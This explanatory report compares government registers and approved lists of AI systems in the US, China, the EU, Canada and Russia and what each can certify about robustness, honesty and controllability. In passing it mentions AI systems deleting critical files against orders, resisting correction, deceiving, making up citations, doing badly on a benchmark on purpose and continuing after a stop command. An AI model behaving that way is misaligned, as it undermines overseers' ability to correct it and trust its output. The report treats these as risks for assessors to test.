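# Government-approved lists of trusted AI systems and the safety properties they can certify

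## What a government list of trusted AI systems claims

A government list of trusted AI systems is an official record of AI products that a public authority has approved, certified or only recorded, so that officials and other buyers know what exists and what they may use. Governments kept such lists for security software and cloud services long before they bought chatbots, and the AI lists use much of the same vocabulary and procedure. "Approved" may refer to a laboratory's examination of a named product or to little more than a signed contract.

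### Registers, approved lists, certificates and permissions

A register is an official record of products or systems, and the simplest kind contains only what somebody has declared. Canada published one in November 2025. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), 42 federal institutions supplied details of more than 400 systems, including what each is for and whether the institution or a vendor built it. The systems range from finished tools to early research that a department is only exploring. An entry shows that a system exists and roughly what it does, but includes no assessment of how well it works.

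An approved list names products that officials may, should or must use for some purpose because those products met stated conditions. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue from which agencies can buy with contract terms already in place. Reuters described the schedule as a list of approved AI vendors in *US agency approves OpenAI, Google, Anthropic for federal AI vendor list* (2025). GSA (2025) said in its announcement that it was focusing on models that put truthfulness and accuracy first, but it described no test of either. The US Senate has approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for its staff under an AI policy that is not public, according to the news site FedScoop, so outsiders cannot learn the conditions.

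A certificate is a narrower, formal statement that a named version of a product, in a named configuration, met stated requirements. South Korea issues certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. A typical one, listed in the public database sec-certs as *V-FRONT v8*, covers login software from the company AirCUVE. The entry gives the version (8), the requirements document that the product met, the certification date (25 February 2026) and the expiry date (25 February 2031). A buyer who is offered version 9 can therefore see that the certificate does not cover it.

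South Korea also has a certificate for trustworthy AI, awarded by its Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA). Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*, reported that the telecoms company KT had received the mark for its language model K 2.5 Pro, separately from the one it already held for an earlier model, K 2.0 Base. But Digital Today reported that TTA has also given the mark to the provincial government of Gyeonggi for the way it organises its decisions about AI. A reader who sees only the mark cannot tell whether it was awarded for a model or for how an organisation makes decisions about AI.

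Permission to operate concerns one organisation's use of a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *authorization to operate* defines it as a management decision in which a senior official authorises a system and explicitly accepts the risk. Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions. Even if the assistant is on an approved list and holds a certificate, a named official at the agency must still decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable for this use, with these claimants' records. FedRAMP, the US programme for assessing cloud services, supplies evidence that many agencies can reuse for that decision.

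### How a product gets onto a list

The procedure varies less than the names. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, divides it into requirements, examination, decision, attestation (the formal statement that the product met the requirements) and surveillance afterwards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft international standard, has nearly the same steps. A scheme consists of the rules and the authority that issues the certificates. The assessor is the laboratory, firm or public body that examines the product.

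The first step is to write the requirements. In the US scheme for security products, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership, military, intelligence and other federal customers help specify what a type of product must do and how a laboratory must test it (NIAP, 2023). Carnahan and Phelps distinguish performance standards, such as the pressure a water pipe must withstand, from design standards, such as a requirement to use copper of a given gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave the manufacturer free to find a better pipe. For the benefits assistant, "must have an input filter" is a design requirement, while "must not disclose one claimant's record to another" is a performance requirement. The second is much closer to what the agency cares about, but the assessor has to decide how many ways of asking for a record to try.

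The vendor then defines what the assessor will examine, which gives it some room to choose a flattering scope. A company might submit a networked device for evaluation but leave out its wireless functions. Without a rule on scope, the certified product can differ a good deal from the one advertised. The US scheme tightened its rule in February 2025. According to the testing laboratory atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, an evaluation must now include the product's core functionality, meaning the primary purpose for which the vendor markets it.

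Next the assessor studies the documents, tests the product and writes a report. The authority reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to approve the product, which must be approved before it goes on the list from which agencies buy. *Information Assurance*, a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, shows this sequence in a simple diagram. One list can also depend on another. The National Security Agency adds a product to its *CSfC Components List*, a catalogue of commercial components for protecting classified information, only after the evaluation is complete and the product has appeared on the partnership's own list.

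After that, somebody has to maintain the listing or withdraw it. Surveillance, in the primer's sense, means checking that the attestation still holds. Authorities may also withdraw a listing for reasons unrelated to the product's behaviour. On 27 February 2026 GSA removed Anthropic from its schedule, citing President Trump's directive that agencies stop using the company's technology. FedScoop reported that the dispute was over limits Anthropic had set on military use. A federal court paused the directive on 26 March, and GSA restored the listing. By October GSA and Anthropic were expanding their dealings, and *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a 40% discount for government buyers. None of the stated reasons concerned a test of Claude, so the removal and restoration were not evidence of a change in its safety.

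### The parts of an AI system

Login software comes as a numbered release. An AI system is harder to pin down, because much of what determines its behaviour sits outside the model. The benefits assistant would consist of at least these parts:

- the weights, the billions of numbers, set in training, that make up the model itself;
- the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation;
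- filters, separate programs that block some questions and some answers;
- tools, such as access to a search engine or to the claimants' database;
- settings, among them reasoning effort, which governs how much computation the model spends before it answers.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add several more, including memory, the sources from which the system retrieves information, and the routing that sends a user's question to one of several models. They point out that the risk can change while the weights stay the same, for example if a company switches on a tool, relaxes a filter's threshold, or routes some users differently at certain times of day. They use the term "configuration drift" for an audit result going out of date in this way.

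Testing only a model's weights can make a system seem safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still help with harm when the software around it chains many tool calls together, while strong controls may keep a model with a worrying tendency to deceive from doing much damage. This is presumably why certifiers tend to ask for a whole system. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify a publicly available AI system using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue requires a clearly defined system in which the AI is one component, so they chose emotion-recognition software as used in one particular project.

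A listing therefore has to state which parts it covers. The GSA schedule lists "Claude", a brand that Anthropic sells to governments as Claude Enterprise, as Claude for Government and through an interface that customers use to build their own software, with their own system prompts and tools. Brundage and colleagues note that developers also make versions for particular customers, including government agencies, and that the guardrails on these may differ from those of the public product. A listing should therefore specify the assessed version, meaning the exact model, settings and surrounding software that the assessor examined. An agency whose assistant differs from that version has to show for itself that the difference is harmless.

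### Robustness, honesty and controllability

Buyers who ask for a "trusted" system usually want several properties at once, and a system can have one without the others.

Robustness means behaving as required even under unusual inputs and deliberate attack. The benefits assistant is not robust if it refuses to show a stranger somebody's file but prints the file when the same request arrives as hidden text in an uploaded document.

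An honest system does not state what it internally represents as false or claim knowledge it lacks. Brundage and colleagues mention a case from a public database of AI incidents in which a book on machine learning contained made-up citations. A model that gives a title and year for a work that does not exist claims knowledge it lacks. An assistant that quotes last year's benefit rate because the agency never updated its database is wrong but not dishonest. A test that counts only wrong answers will not separate dishonesty from error.

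Controllability means that a system accepts correction, limits and shutdown by authorised people. Brundage and colleagues cite systems that permanently deleted critical files. Such a deletion is a failure of control if the operator had forbidden it or told the system to stop. They also distinguish passive loss of control, where people can no longer monitor or correct the system, from active loss of control, where the system resists them. An assessor would look for passive loss in the logs and permissions around the model, and for active loss in what the model does when somebody interrupts it.

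Existing criteria cover some of the three properties better than others. The Fraunhofer catalogue, as Autischer and colleagues describe it, includes fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Robustness and controllability clearly fit into these categories, but no category is specifically about honesty. Transparency comes closest, but a thoroughly documented system can still make things up.

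### Why buyers want a list

Few agencies can test a model themselves. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a limited audit, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that the next level up costs $1 million or more. Anthropic says about 500 US government organisations use Claude. If each bought its own limited audit at the low estimate, they would spend $150 million on one company's product, largely to repeat the same work. Access is also a problem, because most outside evaluators get only what an ordinary customer gets. A public authority or a large auditor has a better chance of seeing internal records.

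The obvious remedy is to share one assessment, which can work across borders, as it does for security products. NIAP wrote in 2023 that 31 nations recognise each other's Common Criteria evaluations, so a vendor can often have a product evaluated once and sell it worldwide. Assessment can also help careful developers compete. Where nobody checks, a careless developer can make the same safety claims at lower cost, and buyers cannot reward the careful one. Brundage and colleagues add that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems when they tested models before release. The developers then addressed those problems, so the testing improved the products themselves.

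But everyone who relies on a shared assessment also shares its mistakes. Evidence of benefit has been thin even in the older field of security evaluation. GAO criticised the US scheme for its lack of performance measures and the difficulty of documenting whether evaluation was effective at all.

### Validity, independence and currency

According to Carnahan and Phelps, the value of an assessment depends on how impartial, consistent and competent the assessor is, what kinds of examination are included, and whether the standard suits its purpose. For a listed AI system, the age of the result also matters because the system keeps changing.

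A certificate is evidence of a property only if the test measures that property. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot and a standard that covers only the cord. The laboratory may do flawless work and issue an accurate certificate, but the heating element can still start a fire. Similarly, an assessor who checks that a vendor has a written policy on accuracy has not shown whether the model invents references. Finding that out requires testing the model.

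Vendor capture occurs when payment, dependence or pressure leads an assessment scheme to serve the companies it assesses. The scheme's list may then look the same from outside as an honest one. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators of the leading AI models depend on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

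The assessed version may not be the one in use. Certification lag is the time between a version being ready for use and being listed, during which buyers must wait or go without the assurance. Drift after certification is the growing difference between the assessed version and the one people run. V-FRONT's certificate lasts five years, which is reasonable for software that stays the same until the customer replaces it. But a vendor who hosts an AI model can change it overnight without the customer doing anything, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Even their limited audit typically takes a few weeks, so its findings could be out of date on the day the authority posts them.

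## What governments' current AI lists check

The United States, China, the European Union and Canada have each set up an official record related to AI, but the four have little in common. US agencies measure how well a model can hack. Chinese regulators want evidence that a chatbot's answers are acceptable. The EU will collect declarations from companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety. Canada keeps an inventory of the AI systems its own departments use. Russia's proposed register would come closest to a literal list of trusted AI.

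### The US benchmark of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring unreleased models to the government.

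Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting several other officials, including the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so ordinary customers could wait longer. Press accounts often mistakenly describe the period as ending with general release.

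A designation means that the NSA considers a model very good at hacking, which makes the designation more like a hazard label than a certificate. A model that falls below the threshold has not passed a safety test either, since it may just be bad at hacking.

The threshold is secret. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts this with the EU's public criteria for sorting AI systems by risk, and notes that the order does not address AI governance outside cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an interest in both defence and attack, which makes sense because a model that can find a hole in a hospital's network can help either the hospital or a thief. When the framework was finished, Stanciuc (2026) described the tests in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’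 hacking powers* as a gauge of offensive capability, and noted that they came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.

Hacking ability affects how much damage a failure of robustness or control could do. If a user persuades a model to ignore its safeguards, the harm could be much greater if the model can break into a power company. But a benchmark of hacking ability does not measure how easily a user could get past the safeguards, or whether the model would stop when told to. It also does not measure honesty, so the process would not flag a model that makes up legal references but cannot hack.

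Still, the benchmark has one advantage over most government lists because officials have to run the model. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises it for this reason. It argues that a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order provided. That seems right for hacking, although outsiders cannot check how good the benchmark is.

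A missing designation is hard to interpret because the model may be below the threshold, its developer may never have asked for one, or the model may be exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy, that it would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models were still less capable than the best American ones, which is one reason to worry about them less. But once thousands of people have copied an open model's weights, its developer can't withdraw it the way it could a hosted model, so the check before release matters most.

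The order has no rule for a model that changes after the NSA has examined it. The unpublished framework may have one, but the few details reported so far suggest that it will leave developers alone. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different groups and compares the results. This is an ordinary way to improve software, and reviewing every variant would be very slow. But several versions of a model may exist at once, so a designation would have to specify which of them the government examined.

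### Trusted partners and the first releases

A "trusted partner" is an organisation that may use a powerful model early. The term does not indicate whether the model is trustworthy. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Governments can list people and organisations for other reasons, as Singapore does with AI testers, but the American list consists of customers.

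The purpose is reasonable, since if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, operators of power grids and banks would want to find their own flaws before attackers get the same tool. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive this kind of help. It does not state what an applicant must show to be trusted.

The government was already approving partners before it had finished the framework. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners whose identities the government knew. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement and a message from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July,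 12 days after the limited release, that the administration had cleared a broad one.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy organisation, argues that this amounts to licensing, even though section 3(c) of the order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance. Its argument relies heavily on what happened on 12 June, ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the public lost access to them. A competitor that had just seen this happen had good reason to agree when the government asked it to delay a launch. The organisation concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

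Two cases are not many, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution. But they show that legally voluntary participation can be hard for a developer to refuse. They also show why buyers should not conclude much from a release. When GPT-5.6 became generally available, customers could infer that the government no longer objected, but not what officials had measured or how the model had performed.

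### The unpublished framework

The government met its deadline of 1 August but did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which was supposed to cover more ordinary matters such as confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

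The White House framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text released, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can design its next model and schedule its launch around them, while a small competitor has to guess what they require.

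The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) presented the group's argument in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen wrote that advanced models should be rigorously tested, but that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Allen also cited the administration's earlier retaliation against AI companies as a reason not to assume its good faith.

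On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official letter and its index, which cover 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority;
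- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared for early access.

The earliest message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the date on the framework.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, as well as legal protections for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It added that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

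Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A published hacking benchmark would tell attackers which skills the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could train a model to do badly on it. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also identify attractive targets. These arguments are much weaker for the general rules. The government could publish who may take part, which kinds of model are exempt and what happens after an update without revealing any test questions. In mid-October Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, still listed the models covered and the people with access to the framework as unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*.

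Buyers may start to rely on the review anyway. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) predicted that banks and other regulated companies could come to treat it as something like a seal of inspection, and that commercial pressure could give the process more force than the word "voluntary" suggests. It also noted that the administration had not released its metrics or reporting requirements, or announced which results it would disclose. A bank that wants an assistant to summarise loan files mainly needs to know whether the assistant invents figures or leaks customers' data. As far as outsiders can tell, the review covers neither. If the bank's risk committee still accepts "reviewed by the US government" as an answer, the review could make the bank less careful than it would have been without one.

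The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes making the process more credible while keeping the benchmark secret. Its main criticism is that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

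This would probably catch some technical errors. It would do less to address the political worry, because the research centres are independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but rely on the government for their contracts. They can disappoint a developer without risking those contracts, but it is less clear whether they can disappoint the Department of War.

A separate agreement may eventually produce broader tests. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. It is not legally binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that officials and companies agreed on 3 December to set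 dates for four of the agreement's goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that they have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An audit of "model safety" could in principle include honesty and controllability, which the hacking benchmark leaves out. However, the companies will hire their own auditors, and the agreement does not provide for a list of audited models.

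### China's filing of generative AI services

Unlike the American system, China's is compulsory, covers hundreds of services and has public pass marks. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publishes the names of services that have completed the filing. It counted 302 by the end of 2024, including 238 that filed that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

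The national standard for these assessments is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. TC260-003 set the following minimums:

| What the assessor examines | Size of the question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
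| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The bank of 2,000 questions has to cover 31 risks. Eight of them concern "core socialist values", a category that includes incitement to subvert the state. Others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, such as the disclosure of personal information. The questions that a service should answer are there to stop a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything, including a student's questions about Chinese history.

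A service that just meets the 90% mark gives an unacceptable answer to one risky question in ten. In a million answers to questions of that kind, this comes to

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 100,000 unacceptable answers.

Most people rarely ask risky questions, so the number in ordinary use should be far lower. If one question in a thousand resembled those in the bank, a million answers would include about 1,000 responses to risky questions, of which about 100 would be unacceptable. The share of risky questions matters as much as the pass mark, but the assessment does not measure it. For a service under deliberate attack, the figure could move back towards 100,000.

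The sample also leaves some uncertainty. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the true rate for such questions could plausibly be about 88% to 92%, which means 80,000 to 120,000 failures per million answers. A larger problem is that the 90% is an overall score. TC260-003 requires at least 50 questions on each kind of discrimination, which is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A service could fail every question about three kinds of discrimination, answer everything else properly, and still expect to score about 92%. The filing would not reveal these failures to the people affected.

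The provider can do the assessment itself or hire somebody else, and it builds its own question banks, so it can choose questions that its model handles well. A local office of the CAC then reviews the material before the national regulator completes the filing. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials also test the models directly with batches of questions. The filing therefore involves more than the provider's own declaration, but the public list does not include each service's score.

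The filing provides useful but limited evidence of robustness. The assessor asks awkward questions, but a fixed bank of them is much easier to pass than an attack in which someone keeps rewording a request until the model complies. The filing is weak evidence of honesty because TC260-003 treats inaccuracy as a risk mainly for specialised services, such as those giving medical information, and an evasive answer to a political question can pass where a truthful one would fail. The tests hardly cover controllability in the sense used here, since refusing a forbidden question does not show that a system will stop halfway through a task when an authorised person tells it to.

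In China, the provider should organise another security assessment after an important update to the model, and must amend its filing within ten working days if the filed details change. Whether a new assessment takes place depends partly on which updates the provider considers important, and a small change to a filter may alter more answers than a new version of the model. Developers who build an app on somebody else's filed model must display that model's name and filing number. Users can then trace the app to a filed service, but they cannot tell from the number whether the app's instructions and filters are the same as those in the original assessment.

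### The EU database and Canada's register

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a public database of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used to select job applicants, judge creditworthiness or decide who is entitled to public benefits. A benefits agency's assistant would probably not count as high-risk if it only answered claimants' questions about opening hours, but it would if the agency used it to decide who receives the money.

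A provider enters its name, the system's name and intended purpose, a short description of the system's data and operating logic, and whether the system is still on the market. The entry also includes a copy of the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements. It usually includes the instructions for use as well. If an outside body issued a certificate, the entry gives its number and expiry date. Public authorities that use high-risk systems must also register. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section the public cannot see, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

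The Act addresses two of the three properties but has no requirement specifically about honesty. High-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and people must be able to oversee and interrupt them. The Act sets no general numerical pass mark comparable to China's 90%. That is defensible, since an acceptable error rate for sorting job applications would be a poor guide for a medical device, but it leaves much of the judgement to the provider.

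For most of the uses that the Act lists, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, though some biometric systems need an outside assessor. An entry in the database is therefore usually the provider's own claim, made in a standard form, for which the provider is legally responsible. Some entries may be for systems that the provider has concluded are not high-risk, because the Act as adopted requires companies to register those systems too if they fall in one of the listed areas. Providers must keep their entries up to date, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

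The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the Council and the European Parliament both backed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Before those dates, a buyer can infer very little from a system's absence from the database.

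Canada's register, by contrast, does not suggest that the systems it lists are approved. Its entries are not based on tests, so an update to a system can make its entry out of date but cannot invalidate a test result. The register gives people a starting point for questions. For example, a journalist or member of parliament can learn from it that a department uses AI to sort applications, which they might not otherwise have known, and then ask the department how often the system gets them wrong.

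### What documents can and cannot show

Most of the evidence behind these lists comes from declarations, instructions, policies and test summaries. These documents are good evidence of what somebody requires or promises. The order of 2 June shows that the United States has no mandatory licence for AI models, and an EU declaration shows that a named company has accepted responsibility for a system. A missing document can also be informative. If a provider cannot produce instructions for stopping its system, the people who run it probably do not know how to stop it.

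Documents are much poorer evidence of what happens in practice. Nobody could have learned from section 3(c) that OpenAI would postpone the open launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That information came from the company's announcement. Similarly, an AI system's instruction manual may describe the stop button accurately, but an agent that has already sent commands to another computer may keep working after someone presses it. To find out whether the button stops the work, an assessor has to start a task, press the button and check what the other computer does.

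A test report is stronger evidence than a policy because someone has run the system, but it covers only the questions asked and the version tested. China's filing includes this kind of evidence, and the NSA's benchmark presumably does too. Buyers can inspect China's pass marks but not the NSA's threshold. The table below shows what kind of evidence each list includes.

| List | What it contains | Robustness | Honesty | Controllability |
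|---|---|---|---|---|
| US covered frontier models | Models above a secret threshold of hacking ability | No publicly known test | Outside the benchmark's stated scope | No publicly known test |
| US trusted partners | Organisations with early access to models | Does not apply: the list is of users | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| China's filing | Generative AI services open to the public | Partial: risky questions with a 90% pass mark | Weak: accuracy matters mainly for specialised services | Very little: refusal of forbidden requests |
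| EU database | High-risk systems, and some that providers consider exempt | Usually the provider's own declaration | No specific requirement | Usually the provider's own declaration that people can oversee and stop the system |
| Canada's register | AI systems in federal institutions | No test | No test | No test |

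## National software registries and Russia's proposed register of trusted AI

A national software register is a list of the programs that a government accepts as domestic. Public bodies have to prefer those programs, and in some sectors they may use only those. Russia has kept such a register since 2016, and in March 2026 its digital ministry proposed another for "trusted" AI models. The first draft required a security check. Three months later the government dropped that check but kept the rules about who owns a model and where it runs, which don't show whether the model is safe.

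### How Russia's software register works

The digital ministry decides which programs to list. By November 2025 the register held more than 28,000 programs from over 10,000 rights holders, according to www1.ru (2025). The rules date from 2015 and mostly concern ownership. A Russian citizen, a public body or a Russian-controlled company must hold the exclusive rights to the program, and control generally means more than half of the shares or votes. The original rules also limited payments to foreigners to less than 30% of the program's revenue. Companies that write software only for their own use have a parallel list with stricter terms. They may not pay foreigners anything for rights or development work, according to *Требования к программному обеспечению и моделям искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a memo from the Russian law firm KKMP.

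Software companies benefit financially from a listing. According to KKMP, operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, have had to use software from one of these two lists since 1 March 2026. A listing also brings tax relief. delret.ru (2025) mentions an exemption from value added tax on sales of rights to the program, and lower profit tax and social insurance contributions for companies that earn at least 70% of their income from IT. Some kinds of income count towards the 70% only if the program is on the register. Suppose a company earns 100 million roubles, of which 60 million already counts as IT income and 15 million comes from licensing a program that must be listed to count. Listing the program would raise the company's IT share from 60% to 75% and qualify its whole business for the lower rates.

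Vladimir Rubanov, who wrote the guidance that the ministry still uses to select entries, described the register's purpose in ComNews' *Реестр отечественного ПО должен гарантировать защиту* (2026) as a kind of guarantee that sanctions cannot take a listed product away from its users. The register was never meant to pick good software, so it contains dozens of similar programs that do not work together, which Rubanov expects the market to sort out. He was speaking on a podcast run by a company in the Astra group, which sells listed software, but his account matches the register's rules.

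The register does not fully guarantee even the supply of software. CNews' *В реестр российского ПО внесли «убийцу» Microsoft Office* (2026) reported in October that the ministry had listed Aris Office, a package meant to replace both Microsoft Office and Acrobat Reader. A single programmer had developed it, and the company's accounts were blocked. A foreign government cannot withdraw Aris Office, but a hospital that depends on it could lose support if that programmer changed jobs.

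The ministry can also remove products. On 12 May 2026 it removed one of the best-known Russian BIOS systems, the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. According to www1.ru's *The first Russian BIOS was removed from the register of domestic software* (2026), it did so because the entry was out of date and the developer, Ricore, had not answered a request to correct it. Neither this decision nor GSA's removal of Anthropic was based on a finding that the product had become less safe.

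### The separate list of trusted software

Russian officials know that a program's ownership does not make it secure, and they have been trying to add a second, stricter list. A developer could choose to have a program that is already on a register examined by an accredited testing centre. According to KKMP's memo, the developer must be able to build and test the program in an isolated environment in Russia, control every update from Russian servers, and fix any vulnerability within 30 days of its publication in the state's threat database. In return, the program gets the highest priority when the most important infrastructure operators buy software.

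The list should have started on 1 March 2026. By mid-September it did not exist, and the ministry told the trade news site CNews that it would be ready by the end of the year. Five organisations would choose the software, but only one was known, Greenatom, which belongs to the state nuclear company Rosatom (CNews, *Минцифры запустит реестр доверенного ПО до конца года*, 2026). A developer whose program met every condition in March therefore had no way to prove it for at least six months.

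In *Минцифры разработало требования к российскому софту* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Российская газета, the large Russian IT company T1 welcomed the new requirements because the old register had confirmed only the rights to the code. Dmitry Chindyaskin of the software company Softline had reservations about a draft condition that a program have no known unfixed vulnerabilities. He said that people regularly find flaws in any complicated program, and that how quickly the developer fixes them matters more than whether the count is zero on the day of the check. The same objection applies to AI models, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate them.

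### Relabelled products and China's approved lists

An ownership rule gives sellers a reason to present somebody else's work as their own. Using open-source code becomes relabelling only when the seller hides where the code came from. Astra Linux, a well-known Russian operating system, derives openly from the international Debian project, and Rubanov argues that no country could afford to write all its software from scratch.

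Two clear cases come from China. In 2018 the company Redcore was promoting its web browser to state customers as home-grown when users found parts of Google Chrome in the installation files. Redcore then admitted that it had built on Google's code. In 2023 Digital Guangdong, a company in the state-owned China Electronics group, presented a tool for programmers called CEC-IDE as a domestic product. The tool was a version of Microsoft's open-source Visual Studio Code, and the company apologised. Ordinary users, not official assessors, noticed the problem in both cases.

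Relabelling also matters for security. When volunteers abroad fix a flaw in an open-source project, every product built on that project needs the same fix, but a buyer who believes a product is entirely domestic will not know to look for it. This is the best argument for one of the new Russian requirements, an up-to-date inventory of a program's components. T1 expects this requirement to force companies to keep proper track of the open libraries they use.

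China's approved lists cover processors, operating systems and databases, and are separate from its filing system for chatbots. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body, published the first results of its "safe and reliable" assessment on 26 December 2023. The centre assesses a product's core technology, its security and the developer's ability to keep producing and supporting it. The public results list each product's name, developer, grade (I or II) and three-year validity period. They do not include test reports, so a buyer can't tell whether a product earned its grade through strong security or a reliable supply chain.

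The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the first list included 18 processors and that government agencies above township level had been told to make "safe and reliable" products a condition of purchase. Developers had to hand over their complete research documentation and code, far more than most assessors of AI models get. But the most important criterion was how much of the design, development and production took place in China. Even so, some of the approved processors used chip designs from Intel or the British company Arm, and the operating systems were derived from Linux.

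### The rise and fall of the "trusted" model

Russia's digital ministry published its draft AI law on 18 March 2026. Government information systems, and the most important infrastructure belonging to the state, could use only "trusted" models from a special register. A benefits agency could not have run its assistant on anything else. KKMP's memo gives three conditions for entry:

- security, which two agencies, the technical security regulator FSTEC and the security service FSB, would define, including checks for vulnerabilities, undeclared capabilities and resistance to outside interference;
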